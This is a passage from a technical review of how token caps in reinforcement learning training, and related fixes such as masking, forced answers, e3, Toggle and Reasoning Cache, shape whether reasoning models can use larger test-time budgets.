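The survey's results are consistent with a learned habit, but they are much weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would provide. Nobody varied the cap while holding everything else fixed, or compared the models with the same models before training. A model may also gain little after 16,000 tokens because it has already finished the problems it can solve. The ten models also had different training histories. Some had learned by imitating a stronger model's long written reasoning, and others had gone through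 reinforcement learning. Setlur and colleagues had reason to expect models to use extra room better after reinforcement learning, but they saw no strong improvement over a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned by imitation alone. They suspect the examples it imitated varied enough in length to prevent a bias toward one length.

The survey describes small open models from early in the development of reasoning models, so it provides little evidence about the much stronger systems of late 2026.

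### Cases where more room still helped

Setlur and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B themselves, using GRPO on the easiest third of the DeepScaleR problems under caps of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. In these experiments, a fixed training cap did not always prevent gains from a larger budget at test time.

The model trained at 4,000 tokens did best when the test budget was also 4,000, and did not improve as the budget rose from 8,000 to 32,000. The larger experiment showed the same pattern. But the model trained at 8,000 tokens kept improving on the 2025 AIME problems up to test budgets of 16,000 and even 24,000 tokens, two to three times its cap. With a budget of 16,000, it also outperformed the model trained at 16,000. The researchers attribute the 16,000-token model's weakness to the difficulty of training on very long responses, where the learning signal is noisier.

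A cap of 8,000 tokens left room for growth in this experiment but almost none in the experiment by Zavidnyi and colleagues, most likely because the problems differed in difficulty relative to the cap. Before training, Qwen3.5-4B usually could not finish a problem from the full DeepScaleR collection within 8,000 tokens, so training constantly penalized long reasoning. The same cap interferes much less on easy problems. Setlur and colleagues found supporting evidence when they added medium and hard problems to the training at 8,000 tokens. The model trained on the mixture scored higher at 8,000 tokens on problems like those in training, but the model trained only on easy problems did better on the AIME with 32,000 tokens. The two experiments also used different base models, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

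Another contrary result comes from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Setlur and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on it under caps of roughly 500 to 1,000 tokens, and the model kept solving more problems at budgets eight to sixteen times larger. On five-digit multiplication, however, a budget sixteen times larger improved accuracy by at most 2%. They attribute the difference to how easily the model can check its own work. Countdown solutions are easy to verify, so the model can keep trying until one works, while checking a long multiplication is about as hard as doing it. When they began by teaching the model to verify intermediate steps in its multiplications, larger budgets helped there too.

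These results show that a model trained under a cap can keep improving when tested with more room. They do not show that the cap was harmless, because the model may still improve less than its base model would have.

### Changing the cap while holding the test budget fixed

Xue and colleagues varied the training cap from 128 to 4,096 tokens, then tested every model with the same 4,096-token limit. Since all the models had equal room in the test, any difference between them must come from training.

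They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on problems about the roots of polynomials. They tested the trained models on new polynomial problems and on a different task, evaluating expressions with mixed arithmetic operations. On the polynomial problems, accuracy peaked at a training cap of 256 tokens and fell slightly at larger ones. On the arithmetic problems, it rose steadily with the training cap across the whole range. Both patterns held whether each model was tested at its own training cap or at 4,096 tokens, so extra room at test time did not make up for a small cap in training.

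The course of training suggests why. Under caps of 128 and 256 tokens, the reward stayed near zero for a long time, then began to rise almost exactly when responses suddenly became much shorter. The models had learned to answer with little working. Under the 4,096-token cap, responses grew longer throughout training.

In one example problem, the models must find the smallest root of 5x³ + 13x² + 4x − 4 = 0, write it as a fraction, and multiply the numerator by the denominator, ignoring signs. The model trained at 128 tokens writes only the answer, 2, which is correct. The model trained at 256 tokens gives the same answer with a short explanation that lists the roots as −4, −2 and 1/2. The actual roots are −2, −1 and 2/5, so two of the three it lists are wrong, and the explanation can hardly be how it found the answer. The model trained at 4,096 tokens lists the possible roots and tests them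 one at a time.

A tight cap can change a model's method as well as its stopping point, which response lengths alone cannot show. A model that has learned to skip the working has little use for extra tokens. However, the experiment is small, with 100 test problems of each kind and three seeds, and its caps of a few hundred tokens are far tighter than those used to train serious reasoning models. It also compared accuracy across training caps at a single generous test budget and did not measure how each model's response length changes as the budget grows. It therefore supports the idea of a lasting effect but does not measure a stopping point.

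Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in chess. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, they trained Qwen3-4B to choose the best move, rewarding only the move, under caps of 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. With 2,048 tokens, the model often worked through the legal moves one after another without much analysis. With 1,024, it settled on responses of about 200 tokens and reached similar accuracy. With 512, training did not converge.

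The 200-token responses are far below the cap, so a cap can push a model toward a brief style without bringing its typical length close to the cap. In the 2,048-token version, responses of 256 to 512 tokens were right 86% of the time, and those over 1,024 tokens only 27%. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the longer responses reflect confusion rather than deeper reasoning, but harder positions would also produce longer responses and more mistakes. They compared models working under their own caps, so their results are evidence about what models learn under a cap, but don't show whether the brief style would persist with more room.

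## Which parts of training make the learned limit persist

To find out why the learned limit persists, researchers have changed parts of the training one at a time.

### How a cap enters GRPO

GRPO samples a group of attempts at each problem and computes each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage determines whether training raises or lowers the probability of the attempt's tokens, and how strongly.

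Take again a group in which two of eight attempts finish with the right answer and six hit the cap. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so:

- mean reward = 2/8 = 0.25
- standard deviation = √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433
- advantage of each success = (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
- advantage of each truncated attempt = (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

Training therefore pushes the model toward the two short successes and away from the six long attempts.

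The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), on the training of a family of open models, expresses the average reward on a problem as

(chance of finishing under the cap) × (accuracy of the finished attempts).

In the example, the model finishes a quarter of its attempts and gets all of those right, so its average reward is 0.25. If it finished half its attempts and got 80% of those right, it would earn 0.40, despite the lower accuracy of its finished answers. Something similar happened when Skywork was trained under a cap of 8,000 tokens, which truncated about 40% of attempts at the start. Over the first 100 steps, the reward rose mainly because fewer attempts hit the cap, while the accuracy of finished attempts fell sharply. Part of that fall may have come from the model finishing harder problems that it had rarely finished before.

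### Changing one part of training at a time

Zavidnyi and colleagues looked for the cause of budget internalization, their name for the effect in which a model trained under a token cap gains little length or accuracy when allowed more tokens than the cap, while its base model still gains. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on DeepScaleR under a cap of 8,000 tokens, then repeated the run, changing one thing each time. The table shows percent accuracy on the AIME problems, with 16 responses per problem.

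| Version | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.2 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
| Standard GRPO | 50.4 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Easier problems | 20.7 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| Harder problems | 43.3 | 54.6 | 54.6 |
| Truncated attempts left out of the update | 38.3 | 59.7 | 59.7 |
| Penalty for overlong attempts | 44.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Answer forced at the cap | 7.0 | 66.1 | 77.2 |
| Different length normalization | 48.4 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
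| Weak anchoring to the base model | 47.1 | 56.2 | 56.2 |
| Strong anchoring to the base model | 32.4 | 69.4 | 70.1 |

No variant matched both the standard run's accuracy at the cap and the base model's accuracy at 64,000 tokens. Each variant was trained only once. In the main experiment, three runs of the standard recipe differed by up to 6 points at 8,000 tokens and 5 points at 64,000, so gaps of that size in the table are weak evidence of a difference between variants.

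### Easier and harder problems

The easier problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The base model ran past 8,000 tokens on 24% of its GSM8K responses, compared with 79% on DeepScaleR and 99% on the harder set, Nemotron-RL-Math-v2. Training on GSM8K led to a modest gain at the cap and a loss of only 6.8 points at 64,000 tokens.

Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest that the many zero scores on hard problems create strong pressure against long reasoning. The GRPO arithmetic complicates this explanation. If six attempts succeed and two hit the cap, each success has an advantage of +0.58 and each truncated attempt has an advantage of −1.73. Training then discourages each truncated attempt three times as strongly as in the earlier example, but the total pressure against truncated attempts is the same.

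The more important difference is probably how long the rewarded responses are relative to the model's usual responses. The base model's median response on GSM8K is 3,744 tokens, so most successes there are of ordinary length. On DeepScaleR the median is 19,056, so any attempt that finishes within 8,000 tokens is unusually short for the model. The model may also have had little to learn from GSM8K, since it already solves 92% of the problems when given enough tokens.

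More truncation did not keep lowering accuracy. Training on the hardest set lowered accuracy at 64,000 tokens about as much as training on DeepScaleR did, perhaps because a group provides no learning signal when every attempt in it hits the cap.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, also found that the difficulty of the training problems matters. They let a 1.5-billion-parameter model write up to 16,000 tokens per attempt during training but rewarded only correct answers within 4,000. When they trained it only on DeepScaleR problems that it solved at most half the time, its responses became far too short and its accuracy when allowed 32,000 tokens fell substantially. When they used the easier problems, response length fell smoothly, and accuracy on the 2025 AIME was about as good as after training on the whole set.

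### Leaving truncated attempts out of the update

Masking an attempt means leaving it out of the update. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open reinforcement learning system, recommends masking truncated attempts because sound reasoning can otherwise lose reward just for being long.

In the experiment by Zavidnyi and colleagues, masking allowed the model to benefit more from a larger token budget. Its accuracy rose by 21 points between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens, compared with 6 points after standard GRPO. But the model trained with masking was less accurate than the GRPO model at 8,000 tokens and only 3 points more accurate at 64,000, a difference that could be due to chance.

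The way GRPO calculates advantages suggests why masking truncated attempts may not be enough. If the trainer excludes them from the group's average as well as from the update, the example group contains only two successes with equal scores, so the model learns nothing from it. If they stay in the average, the two successes keep their advantage of +1.73 and training still favors them. Either way, a response that needs more than 8,000 tokens can never earn a reward.

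Skywork's developers tried two ways of masking truncated attempts when training a 7-billion-parameter model with a cap of 8,000 tokens. When they excluded truncated attempts entirely, the truncated share rose during training. Keeping them in the average score gave an intermediate result. But when tested with 32,000 tokens, both masked versions and the unmasked one reached the same accuracy on the 2024 AIME. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) also reports that more masking made responses grow faster and settle closer to the limit when training models to write code. Scoring truncated attempts as failures evidently creates much of the pressure to be brief, but removing that pressure doesn't guarantee higher accuracy with a larger budget.

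Developers disagree on whether masking helps a model generalize to a larger token budget. The model card for *DeepCoder 14B Preview*, a coding model, credits masking with letting a model trained at 32,000 tokens generalize to 64,000. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) tests this directly by running the last stage of mathematics training, capped at 32,000 tokens, with and without masking. When the budget rose from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, the masked version's score on the 2025 AIME improved from 62.3% to 64.5%, and the unmasked version's from 63.5% to 64.8%. The masked version gained slightly more from the larger budget, but its final score was no higher. On one set of coding problems, the unmasked version was 3 points ahead at 64,000 tokens. Both versions had been trained with masking in earlier stages, so the comparison only tests its effect in the last stage.

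In the same experiments, masking clearly helped under a cap of 8,000 tokens, which about 30% of attempts initially exceeded. *Part I* (2025), which compares common reinforcement learning techniques, also found that masking had substantial benefits at 8,000 tokens but limited benefits on tasks that require long reasoning.

Wu and colleagues let attempts continue past the 4,000-token target, so they could see which of the long ones were correct. When they masked the long correct attempts and scored the long wrong ones as zero, the model wrote longer responses and was more accurate than when all long attempts scored zero. When they masked all long attempts, the model eventually began to produce overlong responses that were almost all wrong. This suggests that the harm comes from penalizing long correct attempts, and that penalizing long wrong ones helps. An ordinary cap cannot separate the two,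 because it cuts off the attempt before the answer appears. Even so, cutting off every attempt at 4,000 tokens gave the best balance of length and accuracy in their comparison.

### Penalizing long attempts or forcing an answer

*DAPO* also proposes a penalty that grows as a response approaches or exceeds its limit. Zavidnyi and colleagues used a version that falls from 0 to −1 over the last 512 tokens before the cap.

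If every failure in a group is a truncated attempt, a truncation penalty changes nothing, because GRPO rescales the rewards. In the first example, replacing the six zeros with −1 gives the same advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. The penalty matters when some attempts finish with wrong answers. Suppose two attempts are right, two finish but are wrong, and four hit the cap. Under standard GRPO, all six failures have an advantage of −0.58. If truncated attempts lose an extra point, the advantages become +1.51 for a right answer, +0.30 for a wrong one and −0.90 for a truncated attempt. Training now encourages the model to finish even with a wrong answer. It would also do so in a group of only wrong and truncated attempts, where standard GRPO gives every attempt an advantage of zero.

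The result fits this arithmetic. With 4,000 tokens, the penalized model scored 27.2% and the standard GRPO model scored 22.7%, but with 64,000 tokens the penalized model scored 6.5 points lower than the standard one. Because there was only one run of each, this only suggests that the penalty makes budget internalization worse.

Forcing an answer had a much larger effect. When an attempt hit the cap, the software closed its reasoning, inserted the start of an answer and allowed up to 120 more tokens. The attempt earned a reward if the answer was right. A long attempt that had already found the answer no longer failed because it lacked an end token, so the pressure to finish early largely disappeared.

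After this training, the model performed almost exactly like the base model at every budget, which removed both the harm and the benefit. This version rewarded the model for answering when interrupted, but the tests gave no credit to truncated responses, so the scores don't measure whether it got better at that.

### Length normalization and anchoring

Standard GRPO averages the update over each response's tokens, so tokens in short responses carry more weight. In the first example, suppose the successes are 5,000 tokens long and the truncated attempts 8,000. Each token in a success has about 4.8 times the weight of a token in a truncated attempt. Dr. GRPO, a variant, divides by a fixed length instead, which reduces the ratio to 3. Zavidnyi and colleagues suspected that this bias toward short successes might cause budget internalization, but changing the normalization made almost no difference.

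Anchoring penalizes KL divergence from the base model. The standard run had no such penalty. Adding one with a coefficient of 0.001 changed little. A coefficient of 0.01 preserved much more accuracy at 64,000 tokens but reduced the gain at the cap from 41 points to 23.

This strongly anchored model is arguably the best compromise in the table. It scored 57.5% with 16,000 tokens, compared with 34.2% for the base model. It was still 4 points ahead at 32,000 and fell behind only at 64,000. The model trained on GSM8K was also ahead of the base model at 32,000 tokens, though it gained less at smaller budgets.

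### Imitating short reasoning and cut reasoning

Zavidnyi and colleagues tested whether budget internalization depends on reinforcement learning by also using supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example responses. The examples were Qwen's own correct responses, and neither training set included penalties for failure.

One training set contained responses that ended naturally within 4,000 tokens. For the other, the researchers took responses that ran longer, cut the reasoning at 4,096 tokens, made the model answer, and kept only those with the right answer. Both training runs used the same settings and number of steps.

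| Version | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3 | 9.2 | 34.2 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
| Naturally short reasoning | 0.3 | 7.8 | 30.3 | 63.5 | 83.0 |
| Cut reasoning | 7.1 | 18.5 | 26.1 | 37.7 | 40.4 |

Training on naturally short reasoning did not reduce accuracy with 64,000 tokens, while training on reasoning that had been cut short roughly halved it. The drop therefore does not require reinforcement learning or negative scores for long attempts, and short examples alone do not cause it. Zavidnyi and colleagues conclude that budget internalization arises when training cuts off reasoning that would otherwise have continued.

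That reading is reasonable, but the two sets probably also differ in difficulty. Problems that the model solves within 4,000 tokens are likely to be easier than those on which it continues, so one model trained on easier problems than the other. A cleaner comparison would use problems that the model only sometimes finishes early, and take both finished and unfinished examples from each.

The model also already writes naturally short responses to those problems, so learning to imitate them requires little change. The cut examples train it to stop reasoning where it would almost certainly have continued. The first result therefore shows that training on naturally short responses is harmless, but not that a model could learn to be much briefer without losing accuracy.

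Training on cut reasoning also doesn't fully reproduce the effect of GRPO. After standard GRPO, accuracy stopped rising at a budget of 16,000 tokens. After training on cut reasoning, it rose by another 14 points between 16,000 and 64,000, so some of the model's correct responses were still very long. Both kinds of training reduced accuracy at large budgets, but only GRPO produced the flat curve that defines budget internalization.

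### Training a model to stop at a fixed length

Other developers have taught a fixed stopping point on purpose. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models trained on reasoning examples of at most 16,000 tokens. The 14-billion-parameter model nevertheless often wrote more than 40,000 tokens, and on LiveCodeBench it reached its maximum context length 60% of the time. As in the experiment with naturally short reasoning, the model did not learn to stop at the maximum length of its training examples.

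The developers then added a second stage of supervised training. They let the model reason for up to 30,000 tokens, selected unfinished responses, inserted the token that ends the reasoning, and had the model write an answer. In these examples, training applied only to that token and the final end token, so the model did not learn to imitate the long reasoning. They also mixed in some ordinary examples.

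An earlier experiment used a limit of 20,000 tokens and included two other versions for comparison. One trained on the whole cut response, including the reasoning, and the other was a control that replaced the cut responses with ordinary examples. The table gives percentages for the 2024 AIME and LiveCodeBench.

| Second stage of training | AIME unfinished | AIME accuracy | Coding unfinished | Coding accuracy |
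|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 55.0 | 60.0 | 28.6 |
| Control | 15.1 | 56.5 | 24.2 | 46.0 |
| Cut at 20,000, whole response | 34.0 | 51.3 | 39.7 | 33.6 |
| Cut at 20,000, end tokens only | 0.6 | 35.4 | 0.5 | 41.8 |
| Cut at 30,000, end tokens only | 0.1 | 55.4 | 0.1 | 42.5 |

Training on the end tokens almost eliminated unfinished responses. With a 30,000-token limit, accuracy changed little, falling 1.9 points on the 2025 AIME and rising 2.8 on graduate-level science questions. With a 20,000-token limit, it fell about 20 points on each year's AIME. Most responses still running at 30,000 tokens would probably never have succeeded, while many of those still running at 20,000 probably would have. The large gain in coding accuracy is not good evidence for the method, because the control, which had no cut responses, gained more.

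Training on the whole cut response mostly made the problem worse. On the science questions, it raised the share of unfinished responses from 18.2% to 49.6%. Teknium and colleagues suspect that selecting very long responses taught the model habits that prolong reasoning, such as repeatedly starting sentences with "Alternatively". Zavidnyi and colleagues also trained on cut reasoning, but their model became more accurate at small budgets. This may be because they kept only examples with right answers, or because their examples had one stopping token per 4,096 tokens of reasoning instead of one per 20,000.

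Teknium and colleagues describe the result as a counting behavior, in which the model stops after a certain number of tokens, but their measurements don't establish that. They report how many responses hit the token limit but not where the others stopped, so the model trained at 20,000 tokens might often have stopped much earlier. They also tested the final version under only one limit, 40,960 tokens for the prompt and response together. It almost always stopped by itself with roughly 10,000 tokens to spare beyond its training point, which counts against the external-limit hypothesis. Nobody tested it with a limit of 10,000 or 100,000 tokens.

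Training on truncated reasoning need not teach a model a single stopping point. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia truncated only 3% of the reasoning examples, at a range of lengths, to prepare the model for software that ends its reasoning at a budget the user chooses. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) reports that without truncated examples, the model tended to make up for the lost reasoning by writing longer answers, and that training on them stopped this.

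### Drift and short training runs

General drift from the base model is a rival explanation for budget internalization. Reinforcement learning can change a model in ways that the reward does not require, and the ability to reason productively at length might fade with or without a cap. The anchoring result fits this explanation and the one based on stopping points equally well, since the penalty restrains every kind of change. The variants that came closest to the base model at 64,000 tokens also gained little at the cap, so they may have changed the model less. Zavidnyi and colleagues did not measure how far each version had moved from the base model, so the question remains open.

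Drift from the base model is not a convincing explanation on its own. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* trained a 7-billion-parameter model through six stages of reinforcement learning with no anchoring, under caps that rose from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. The model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME with 32,000 tokens increased from 48.4% to 64.8%. Extensive training can therefore improve long reasoning when the later caps leave room for it. A direct test would train one model under a tight cap and another under a cap too high to matter, stop both at the same distance from the base model, and compare them at 64,000 tokens.

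Short training may also explain some of the accuracy that Zavidnyi and colleagues' model lost. In AceReason's first stage, which capped responses at 8,000 tokens, accuracy on the 2025 AIME fell from 48.4% to 44.6% after 1,200 steps, then recovered to 46.8% after 2,300. Wu and colleagues also saw accuracy with 32,000 tokens fall and then recover under one of their reward schemes. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained for 300 steps with 256 attempts each, while each AceReason step used at least 1,024. However, Zavidnyi and colleagues' model lost more than 20 points, far more than the AceReason model's temporary drop.

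Skywork's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model is the clearest evidence that a training cap need not reduce accuracy at larger budgets. Its first training stage capped responses at 8,000 tokens and gave truncated attempts zero reward. After that stage, with 32,000 tokens available, its average response on the 2024 AIME had fallen from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400. Its accuracy was about the same as before training, so the shorter responses apparently didn't leave out reasoning that it needed. The cap was less restrictive than the one in the experiment by Zavidnyi and colleagues, truncating 40% of attempts at the start of training instead of about 79%.

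## Training methods meant to let models use more than their training budget

The most direct way to avoid a learned limit is to raise the training cap. When Xue and colleagues did so, accuracy on a task outside the training set kept improving. But *Reasoning Cache* gives two reasons why this is not enough. Reinforcement learning requires much more compute and becomes less effective as responses get longer, and a new test may always contain problems that need more tokens than the cap allowed. In its experiments on a 4-billion-parameter model, the researchers could reliably use at most 32,000 tokens. Other methods keep the training cap moderate and try to preserve the model's ability to go beyond it.

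### e3: learning to keep trying

Setlur and colleagues' method, e3, begins with a model that is better at one skill than another, usually better at checking an answer than at finding one. They call this difference an asymmetry. By their definition, a model uses an asymmetry if its responses earn more reward when they combine the two skills, even though a perfect solver would need only one of them. In Countdown, a perfect solver would write the right equation at once, but a real model has to guess, check and guess again. In one of the paper's examples, the model must make 466 from 14, 37, 56, 61 and 65. It finds 37 × 14 − 56 + 65 − 61 on the last of 24 numbered steps, most of which are failed guesses.

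This is why a larger token budget helped the Countdown models far more than the multiplication models, which could not easily check their work. During training, raising the cap from 512 to 2,048 tokens made Countdown responses longer and more accurate. On multiplication, accuracy stopped improving above a cap of 2,048, and responses stayed well short of the limit.

The second part of e3 is learning from failed attempts. Setlur and colleagues tested its effect by comparing ordinary GRPO with a version that learns only from successful attempts. On Countdown, with a cap of about 2,000 tokens, ordinary GRPO steadily increased the number of checks per response. In the other version, the number of checks and the response length both leveled off, and accuracy was lower. They attribute the difference to how training on a wrong answer lowers the probability of its end token, which shifts some of that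 probability to words such as "Wait" that begin another try.

Models trained only on successes became less varied in their choice of tokens, and when allowed to run beyond the cap, their responses ended in repeated text more often than those of models that learned from failures. A model caught in such a loop rarely stops by itself, so learning from failures may help a model finish as well as continue.

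The third part raises problem difficulty and the token cap together. Setlur and colleagues tested this on Countdown by training first on three-number puzzles and then on six-number ones. One run had a cap of about 1,000 tokens throughout, while the other began with 256. The second run did better on the six-number puzzles. The first model had so many tokens for the easy puzzles that it learned to make many hasty attempts. It wrote at most three equations per attempt, but a six-number puzzle needs five.

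For their final model, Setlur and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on easy DeepScaleR problems under a cap of 8,000 tokens, then on medium and hard ones under a cap of 16,000. They tested it with up to 32,000 tokens on the 2025 AIME and on HMMT, another high-school mathematics competition. The table gives percentages.

| Model | AIME, one attempt | AIME, any of 32 | HMMT, one attempt | HMMT, any of 32 |
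|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.5 | 65.2 | 22.2 | 54.9 |
| After e3 | 43.8 | 67.2 | 24.7 | 56.1 |

Accuracy was still rising between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, although the paper shows this gain only as a curve. The e3 model was more accurate than its base model when both had large token budgets, unlike the models that Zavidnyi and colleagues trained under tight caps. The improvement was much smaller when the model got 32 attempts at each problem, so e3 mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

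### When failed attempts lengthen reasoning and when they shorten it

Setlur and colleagues found that learning from failures makes reasoning longer, while Zavidnyi and colleagues found that penalizing truncated attempts makes it shorter. These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of failure.

Suppose four of eight attempts are right, three finish with a wrong answer and one hits the cap. GRPO gives each success an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The failures therefore lower the probability of stopping in three attempts and of continuing in only one. If instead two attempts are right and six hit the cap, every failure lowers the probability of continuing.

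In the first group, the four successes also make their own end tokens more probable. But those end tokens follow right answers, so a model that can check its work can learn to stop after an answer that passes and continue after one that fails. If the model cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, the pressures to stop and to continue largely cancel. That would explain why, in another of Setlur and colleagues' results, a model without checking skill made about the same number of checks on multiplication whether or not it learned from failures.

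The training conditions fit this account. Most failures in Zavidnyi and colleagues' training were truncations, whereas Setlur and colleagues began with easier problems, on which far more attempts could finish. The clearest evidence is Setlur and colleagues' run with a 4,000-token cap. It used the same algorithm and easy problems as their successful run at 8,000 tokens, but the model learned to stop early with wrong answers.

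The two papers also masked different failures. Setlur and colleagues discarded all failed attempts, including finished ones, while Zavidnyi and colleagues discarded only truncated ones. Neither paper tested discarding only finished wrong answers, so that the model still learns from truncated attempts. If this account is right, that training should shorten responses the most.

### Choosing a cap that most responses fit

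Setlur and colleagues advise choosing the smallest cap under which the model can complete most of its responses and still improve beyond the cap. They turn this into a rule for each stage of training:

choose the smallest B ≥ B₀ for which J(2B) ≤ κ × J(B).

J(B) is the current model's accuracy on the next set of problems with a budget of B tokens. B₀ is a reasonable minimum, such as the average length of the model's responses, and κ is a number slightly above 1. With the paper's choice of κ = 1.2, a cap of 8,000 tokens qualifies if accuracy is 50% with 8,000 tokens and 58% with 16,000, but it is too low if accuracy with 16,000 is 65%.

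The formula is looser than the advice because it measures accuracy, not finished responses. A cap at which the model solves nothing would pass if it also solved nothing at twice that cap, so the minimum B₀ has to rule out such cases. Setlur and colleagues present the formula as a rule of thumb. Memory limits also influenced their choice of 16,000 tokens over 24,000 for the second stage.

Even so, the rule would have rejected both the 4,000-token and 8,000-token caps that Zavidnyi and colleagues used for Qwen in their main experiment. Half of Qwen's responses to those problems were at least 19,000 tokens long, so the average must have been above 9,500, which is more than either cap.

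There is no sharp threshold, though. Skywork's accuracy held steady under a cap that many attempts exceeded at first. The model trained on grade-school problems lost a little accuracy at the largest budget, even though most of its responses fit within its cap. A suitable cap mainly avoids penalizing long reasoning, and the model still needs problems on which further attempts help.

### Toggle: alternating between short and long

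Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes an open model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The developers had previously given each training problem its own token budget to make reasoning more concise. They report that models trained under rigid budgets often could not use additional tokens to solve complex problems and fell back on shortened reasoning, which they call "length-overfitting". This closely resembles budget internalization, which Zavidnyi and colleagues described later that year.

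Their remedy, Toggle, switches between two reward rules every m training steps. If r is the ordinary reward for a response, the rules are:

- in the limited phase, r if the response fits the problem's budget or the model's average score on the problem is below λ, and 0 otherwise;
- in the unlimited phase, r, for any response up to the maximum length.

The developers set each problem's budget at a chosen percentile of the lengths of the model's own correct responses to it. Suppose six of eight responses are correct, with lengths of 4,000, 6,000, 8,000, 10,000, 14,000 and 20,000 tokens. If the percentile is the median, the budget is 9,000 tokens. With λ at 0.5, the budget applies, so the three longest correct responses get no reward in the limited phase but full reward in the unlimited phase. If only three of the eight responses were correct, the average score would be below λ and the budget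 would not apply.

The developers calculate the budgets once, at the start of training. Recalculating the budgets as responses got shorter could keep lowering them. Applying the budgets only to problems the model usually solves also protects long reasoning on hard problems.

Nothing in the description suggests that the model receives any signal of which phase it is in. It therefore can't learn a different length for each phase and has to learn a compromise between the limited and unlimited phases. It can still learn to write less on problems that are easy for it and more on hard ones, but adapting to difficulty would not by itself make it write more when a user raises the limit.

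Kimi Team tested Toggle on an earlier model, K2 Thinking. Toggle shortened output by 25 to 30% on average, with a negligible effect on performance. Repeated checks and mechanical calculations became much rarer. When the team trained only on mathematics and programming, responses to science and general-knowledge questions also became shorter, with marginal losses in accuracy.

The report compares K2 Thinking before and after Toggle. This is good evidence that Toggle saves tokens without much harm at the budgets tested, but it does not show whether alternating the phases is what preserves the model's ability to use more tokens. The report also has no data on length-overfitting itself. It does not give accuracy at several budgets for a model trained under rigid limits, or compare such a model with one trained by Toggle. The developers' account of length-overfitting is still useful because their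 model is far larger than those in the controlled experiments.

### Anytime reasoning: training over many cutoffs

A third approach prepares the model for interruption at any point. In *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, the model thinks until it closes its reasoning or reaches 8,000 tokens. The software then cuts copies of that thinking at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, and has the model write four short answers from each copy. If the thinking ended before a cutoff, the copy contains all of it. The total reward is a weighted average of the answers' scores at the four cutoffs.

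Suppose a response reaches the right answer shortly before 6,000 tokens, so the answers from its four cutoffs score 0, 0, 1 and 1. With equal weights, the tokens before 6,000 get credit for both successes, or 0.5, while later tokens get 0.25. Budget relative policy optimization, the method in the title, also subtracts a baseline that combines the scores at earlier cutoffs with the average for other attempts at the same question, so later tokens earn less additional credit once an earlier cutoff has produced the right answer.

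The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepScaleR. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on five sets of mathematics problems. The middle column averages over 32 budgets, from 250 to 8,000 tokens in steps of 250.

| Training | All budgets up to 8,000 | Budget of 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8 | 45.6 |
| GRPO | 43.0 | 50.7 |
| New method, rewarded only at 8,000 | 44.9 | 52.7 |
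| New method, more weight on later cutoffs | 45.6 | 52.6 |
| New method, equal weight on all cutoffs | 46.0 | 52.5 |

Compared with rewarding only the last cutoff, rewarding all four equally raised average accuracy across the budgets by 1.1 points but lowered accuracy at the largest budget by 0.2 points. Most of the advantage over GRPO therefore came from other parts of the method, such as training the model to write answers from unfinished thinking.

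In these tests, as in training, the software prompts the model to answer when the budget runs out. That may be why this method produced gains, while Zavidnyi and colleagues' forced-answer training, which was tested without that prompt, produced almost none.

Adding rewards at the earlier cutoffs to GRPO also made the model think for less time than under ordinary GRPO, even with the full 8,000 tokens available. These rewards encourage the model to reach the answer early but give it little direct incentive to stop afterward, because if it reaches a right answer and continues without changing it, it scores the same at every later cutoff as if it had stopped.

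The researchers also trained a version with eight cutoffs up to 16,000 tokens and found similar advantages. They did not test either version above its training maximum, so their results concern interruption within the trained range. *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) objects that because the method trains thinking and answering separately, learning to answer cannot improve the model's thinking. The objection seems a little too strong, since both parts typically use the same network and training either part changes that network.

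### Reasoning Cache: moving the limit outside the model

*Reasoning Cache* has the model reason over several turns instead of writing one longer response. In the first turn, the model reasons about the problem for up to 16,000 tokens. It then writes a one- or two-paragraph summary, limited to about 2,000 tokens, and the software discards the full reasoning. In the next turn, the model sees only the problem and the summary, and reasons for up to another 16,000 tokens. After a preset number of turns, the software takes the last piece of reasoning as the final response. Twelve turns give a total reasoning budget of 192,000 tokens.

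The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, can do this without special training. To make it better at using summaries, the researchers ran three turns on each training problem and sampled two of the summaries. The model then made eight attempts from each, and GRPO was used to reward correct answers. Later in training, the researchers stored summaries and reused them as starting points, so the model could practice late turns without generating the whole sequence each time.

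On the November 2025 HMMT, the original model scored 39.8% with one response of up to 16,000 tokens and 56.7% with twelve turns. The specially trained model scored 66.3% with twelve turns, so almost two-thirds of its gain over the original model's single response came from the repeated turns alone. *Reasoning Cache* reports that the specially trained model scored about 70% with a total of 512,000 tokens. A third model, trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with a 32,000-token cap, scored 48.3% with a single response and 60.2% with twelve turns. On the 2025 AIME, the specially trained model scored 74.9%, below the 81.3% that a related model built for long reasoning scored with a single response.

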